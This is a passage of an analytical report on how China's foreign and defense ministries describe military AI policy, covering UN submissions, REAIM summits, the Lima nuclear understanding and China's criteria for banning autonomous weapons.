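The ministry went further on 7 August, when a reporter asked spokesperson Chen Xi how the armed forces would act on Xi Jinping's speech about military modernization to the Politburo, the party's leadership body. In the official text, Chen said they would speed up the supply of advanced combat power and "gradually build an intelligentized military system" (逐步构建智能化军事体系). Xinhua printed the same wording. Chen seems to have taken this phrase, too, from Xi Jinping. RT's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026) reports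 that Xi told the Politburo the armed forces should make more use of unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually establish such a system.

Chen gave no examples, but Chinese forces were already working on some. Three days before he spoke, Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, described an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources.

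### Whether this contradicts the calls for restraint

Critics could easily accuse China of building what it asks others to limit. On 30 July, Jiang opposed "weaponizing" AI and starting an arms race, and eight days later Chen announced the intelligentized military system. Many in China made the same complaint about Washington in 2023, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

China's position allows a country to modernize its forces and still call for restraint. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, China accepted that countries may develop "legitimate defense capabilities" (正当国防能力), but objected to using AI to seek absolute military advantage or harm the reasonable security interests of others. Zhang Junshe's remark that intelligentization had only just begun helps this argument, since a military at an early stage can more easily deny that it seeks absolute superiority. Chinese military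 writers also treat intelligentization as unavoidable. A PLA Daily article of 24 October on the subject opens with Friedrich Engels's observation that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

The reply is consistent with most of what Jiang said. He objected to militarizing AI without limits, to its "excessive" influence on decisions about war and to "absolute" hegemony, and each qualifier allows for a large Chinese program. At least as Semafor describes it, the strike planning system is also compatible with his demands on human control, because commanders and pilots still make the decisions. It might not be compatible if they routinely approved the software's choices without checking them.

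Jiang's opposition to "weaponizing" AI is harder to defend. If he meant putting AI into weapons, China is doing what he opposed. He probably meant using AI to put pressure on other countries, since he used the word alongside "politicizing" AI and stretching the concept of national security, which are common Chinese complaints about American technology restrictions. But the ministry has not explained the term, and the reporter's question was about military AI.

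A larger weakness of the reply is that China has not said how to tell legitimate defense from the pursuit of absolute advantage, or when AI's influence on a decision becomes excessive. Each government can therefore decide that its own program is defensive. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), published on 3 November, calls the study of how AI aids combat a key to gaining operational advantage (作战优势). An army can seek operational advantage without seeking absolute advantage, but an opponent cannot know where China would stop.

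China's statements don't contradict each other outright, mainly because their calls for restraint would require so little. The most specific is the demand for human control of weapons, which Jiang applied to military AI in general, including China's. Chen did not repeat it when he described the system China intends to build, and it doesn't appear in Guo's account of Zhang Xiaogang's budget briefing either.

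## How the foreign and defense ministries divide the work

Most of the language that Wu Qian and Jiang Bin used about military AI was already in papers that Chinese diplomats had submitted to other governments. Most public statements since 2024 fit this pattern, with the foreign ministry writing and negotiating the policy and the defense ministry applying the policy's language to current events and speaking for the armed forces. However, the foreign ministry also speaks for the armed forces when it addresses other governments.

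### The April 2025 submission

The foreign ministry's fullest recent text on the subject is *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China submitted to the United Nations under a General Assembly resolution of 2024. In it, China promotes a concept it calls "people-centered military AI" (以人为本的军事人工智能) and sets out five principles:

- **Prudence and responsibility:** Countries may develop legitimate defense capabilities, but they should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or harm the legitimate security interests of others. They should avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race.
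- **People-centered:** Humans bear final responsibility and control the weapon systems. Military uses of AI should respect human dignity and human rights.
- **AI for good:** Military AI should help maintain peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
- **Agile governance:** Governments should assess risks early, train personnel and limit proliferation, without hindering innovation or peaceful uses.
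- **Multilateralism:** The United Nations should play its part, and rules should rest on broad participation and consensus.

Just before this list, China names the AI Governance Initiative and quotes its sentence on a "prudent and responsible attitude", which is the source of the first principle. Agile governance also comes from the initiative's proposal on testing AI in general. In the submission, China applies agile governance to armed forces and adds that each country should write its own rules to suit its national conditions.

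China includes the four-part security formula but does not name the Global Security Initiative. The fifth principle is still close to item 15 of the initiative's Concept Paper, and the English versions of both weaken "universal participation" to "broad participation".

The rule against "absolute military advantage" (绝对军事优势 in China's own text) uses a different term from Jiang Bin's in March 2026, when he opposed "absolute military hegemony" (绝对军事霸权). Advantage means being stronger than other militaries, so the rule could limit any major power, including China. Hegemony refers to how a country uses its strength, and Chinese officials deny that China wants it. Wu Qian said "China does not seek hegemony" in November 2024, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense transcript. Jiang's wording therefore suited a criticism of the United States without implying any limit on Chinese capabilities.

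The foreign ministry did not adopt Jiang's wording. In 2021, Ambassador Li Song opposed seeking "absolute military superiority", as the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported. Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, used the same English phrase at the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 8 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Jiang's phrase looks like a spokesperson's variation rather than a change of policy.

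### Who speaks for China, and which initiative they cite

The table covers the main statements by foreign ministry officials since 2024. Several are available only as summaries, so an official may have named an initiative that the summary leaves out.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Initiative named | On human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ma Shengkun, REAIM summit, Seoul | None reported | None reported |
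| February 2026 | Li Chijiang, REAIM summit, A Coruña | None reported | Weapons always under human control |
| 15 June 2026 | Shen Jian, UN exchanges on military AI | Global Governance Initiative | Weapons under human control at all times |
| 21 August 2026 | Sun Xiaobo, conference on AI and development, Xi'an | The four global initiatives and the AI Governance Initiative | AI always under human control |
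| 23 September 2026 | Fu Cong, UN Security Council | None reported | Humans keep the final decision |
| 8 October 2026 | Sun Xiaobo, General Assembly's disarmament committee | None reported | Weapons under human control |
| 24 November 2026 | Fu Cong, UN Security Council | None reported | AI always under human control |

At a UN meeting about military AI, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, cited the Global Governance Initiative, Xi's broad proposal of 2025, rather than the AI Governance Initiative. He said the broader proposal offered guidance on governing AI and other emerging technologies, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). His choice was surprising because the AI initiative was the obvious one to name, and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had cited it in the Security Council nine months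 earlier (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)). Diplomats, like defense spokespeople, seem to prefer Xi's most recent proposal.

Officials cite the Global Security Initiative in broader speeches. In February 2026, Shen named it alongside the other three global initiatives when he introduced China's overall approach to arms control at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Defense minister Dong Jun used it in much the same way at the Xiangshan Forum.

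Sun spoke in Xi'an as the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, less than two months before he spoke in New York as its head of arms control. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) said that Xi's initiatives had "pointed the way" for the world and went through Xi's July speech on AI at length. He warned that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure, but he did not discuss military AI. In this speech, the ministry treated the AI Governance Initiative as a document about civilian technology.

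Officials also changed the list of principles. In June, Shen listed four: peace and justice, prudence and responsibility, humanitarian principles, and multilateral consultation. In October, Sun listed four different ones: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation, and inclusive consultation. Neither list includes "AI for good." Sun made human control a separate principle, whereas in 2025 it was part of the people-centered principle. The demands under these principles are largely the same as in the April 2025 submission.

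The two ministries spoke on consecutive days in September 2026. On 23 September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" (谨慎负责任态度), which differs slightly from the wording of the AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua reports that he also opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians, and said humans must always hold "the final decision-making power" (最终决策权). Jiang Bin made his three demands about military AI the next day.

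Both men used Xi's new slogan, 向上向善. The rest of their wording differs enough that Jiang was probably not working from Fu's speech, so the defense ministry does more than repeat the foreign ministry's latest text. Fu's version could also be stricter, though the report of his speech doesn't define "the final decision". If it means the decision to carry out each attack, having a person watch a weapon and be able to stop it would not meet his standard.

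Fu spoke about the subject again on 24 November. Xinhua's Chinese report included his demand that AI always remain under human control. Its English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), omits this demand but keeps his objections to violating other states' sovereignty and to "overstretching the concept of national security".

### The REAIM summits

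China endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the documents at the next two. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, it was among roughly 30 countries that sent government representatives but did not back the "blueprint for action". Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general of the Department of Arms Control, led the Chinese delegation. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that he asked major powers to be prudent and to respect other countries' security concerns. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning then listed the five principles that China submitted to the United Nations seven months later.

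The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, though RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, later counted 40. Like China, the United States declined to sign, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The declaration's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. China had already accepted human responsibility in its own papers, so that principle is unlikely to be why it declined.

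China's statement from this summit fits the simple account least well. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the statement and attributes it to the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, whose deputy director-general, Li Chijiang, led the delegation. Li repeated the five principles. He also described "military intelligentization" as a major trend in armed forces worldwide and said that China would advance it according to its security needs and the requirements of its armed forces. He promised that China would not engage in an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency".

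This statement about what the Chinese military would build came from a diplomat. Li made it about five weeks before Zhang Xiaogang listed intelligentization among the uses of the defense budget, and six months before Chen Xi spoke of an "intelligentized military system". The defense ministry is therefore not the only body that speaks for the armed forces. Military officers may have helped write or approve Li's text, particularly since the Central Military Commission has its own arms control office, but the translated statement doesn't include any account of how it was prepared.

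Audience explains how the two ministries divide statements on military AI better than subject does. The foreign ministry speaks for the whole country, including its military, in negotiations with other governments over rules. Defense spokespeople mostly answer reporters. Dong Jun's speeches are a partial exception because he addresses foreign officials about security, but his reported remarks on AI are far less detailed than the diplomats' papers.

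The translated statement does not explain why China refused to join the declaration. The reasons in the same article come from Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the text could entrench Western technological dominance, and that China was still catching up and needed room to develop its own systems. He added that no government could easily verify such rules, because military AI involves secrets. These motives are plausible, but neither ministry gave them as China's official reasons.

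### The understanding on nuclear weapons

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project.

On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry announced what the two presidents had agreed about nuclear weapons. The sentence on this is near the end of the ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which does not otherwise mention military AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which repeats the point and adds that the presidents stressed the need for a "prudent and responsible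 attitude" in developing military AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has a similar sentence, with "manner" instead of "attitude", and so uses a phrase that China had promoted since 2021.

Twelve days later, at a defense ministry press conference, a reporter asked Wu Qian about relations between the two militaries after Lima. Wu spoke about dialogue, equality and trust. The full transcript doesn't mention the nuclear understanding or rules for military AI. When another reporter asked about the Zhuhai air show, Wu praised two examples of Chinese unmanned weaponry, a combat vessel and a "Machine Wolf combat squad". The ministry left the nuclear understanding to the diplomats on this occasion, though it may have discussed it at other times.

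China declined to back the Seoul blueprint two months before Lima. The blueprint also called for human control in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Northeast Herald's *REAIM summit*, so China may have objected to another part of it. The Lima statement was also easier to accept because it was a single sentence between two presidents and set no procedures. It does not settle whether AI may advise the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons.

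Xi and the American president decided in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

### What "human control" can mean

Neither ministry's 2026 statements explain how much a person must do to keep a weapon under control. The most detailed guidance is still in the papers China wrote for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China proposed five criteria for a prohibited weapon there in 2018 and repeated them in its July 2022 working paper. The criteria are lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing, and evolution (learning that takes the weapon beyond what humans expected). The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes the 2018 definition as "somewhat narrow".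 The lethality criterion exempts reconnaissance drones, however autonomous they are. On a literal reading of the autonomy criterion, one human intervention during the task is enough to exempt a weapon. Humanitarian law already forbids the indiscriminate killing described in the fourth criterion, whether or not the weapon uses AI.

Few militaries would want a weapon that meets every criterion, because they would gain little from a machine that they can't recall and that doesn't distinguish between the enemy and everyone else.

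China has a separate test for acceptable weapons, which depends mainly on whether people can suspend the weapon at any time and whether it follows humanitarian law. A drone that patrols an area, selects a radar station and attacks it without human approval could be acceptable if an operator can call it off at any time and it can reliably tell a radar station from a hospital. Human control in this sense means that a person supervises the weapon but need not approve each attack.

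The two categories also leave out some weapons. Suppose that nobody could recall the same drone after launch, but it attacked only radar stations and never learned anything new. It would not meet all five criteria for a ban, but it would not be acceptable either, because people could not suspend it. China doesn't explain how to treat such weapons. In the paper, it describes the criteria as "not limited to" these five and invites more precise tests of autonomy and evolution. But if a weapon must meet every criterion, each additional one makes the ban narrower.

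Wu and Jiang may have had a stricter standard in mind than the working paper's when they demanded human control of weapons. If they meant the working paper's standard, their demand is compatible with many autonomous weapons, including many that China might want to build.

The definition remains a proposal. The convention's members decide by consensus, and at their review conference in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling its legal status. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

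### The charge of deliberate ambiguity

In 2023 the newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that China appeared to practice "strategic ambiguity" on military AI. It suggested that China did this to keep its account of its peaceful rise consistent, make its own autonomous weapons look legitimate, and restrain the more advanced American ones.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the five criteria exclude many weapons that could still break humanitarian law, such as those that fail to recognize civilians in a crowded area. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a machine operates largely on its own and the "appropriate" level of human involvement is loosely defined. China supports a binding treaty, but only "when the conditions are mature", after countries agree on definitions. It abstained in November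 2025 when 156 countries backed a General Assembly resolution urging progress on a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

China made its case for a narrow ban in its 2022 paper, before either article was published. It argues that the convention was never meant to outlaw all conventional weapons, and that talks will fail if they extend to every technology with both civilian and military uses. It also argues that autonomy in one stage of an attack, such as observation, does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defense and even limit peaceful technology. China would regulate weapons outside the ban according to their type and level of risk.

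This is a reasonable argument for not banning autonomy itself, but a much weaker one for requiring all five criteria at once, since China could allow reconnaissance drones and defensive systems and still ban any lethal weapon that nobody can stop. The paper also lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so the regulation would depend on governments judging themselves.

China's definition of prohibited weapons is fairly clear and has changed little since 2018, but its standards for everything else, such as "human control" and "legitimate defense capabilities", are vague. It is harder to establish whether Chinese officials keep these standards vague on purpose. The vagueness serves China's interests, as Geopolitechs and Mako both point out, but governments also use broad terms because they have not settled the details or because other countries won't agree on narrower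 ones. Jin Liang, in turn, accused Washington in 2026 of avoiding explicit obligations in order to retain "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons.

China could answer part of the criticism without waiting for a treaty by publishing how its legal reviews of new weapons treat autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, requires these reviews. Mako writes that China discloses very little about them, and that other major powers are similarly secretive. Publishing this information would provide some of the "policy transparency" that Li promised in Spain.
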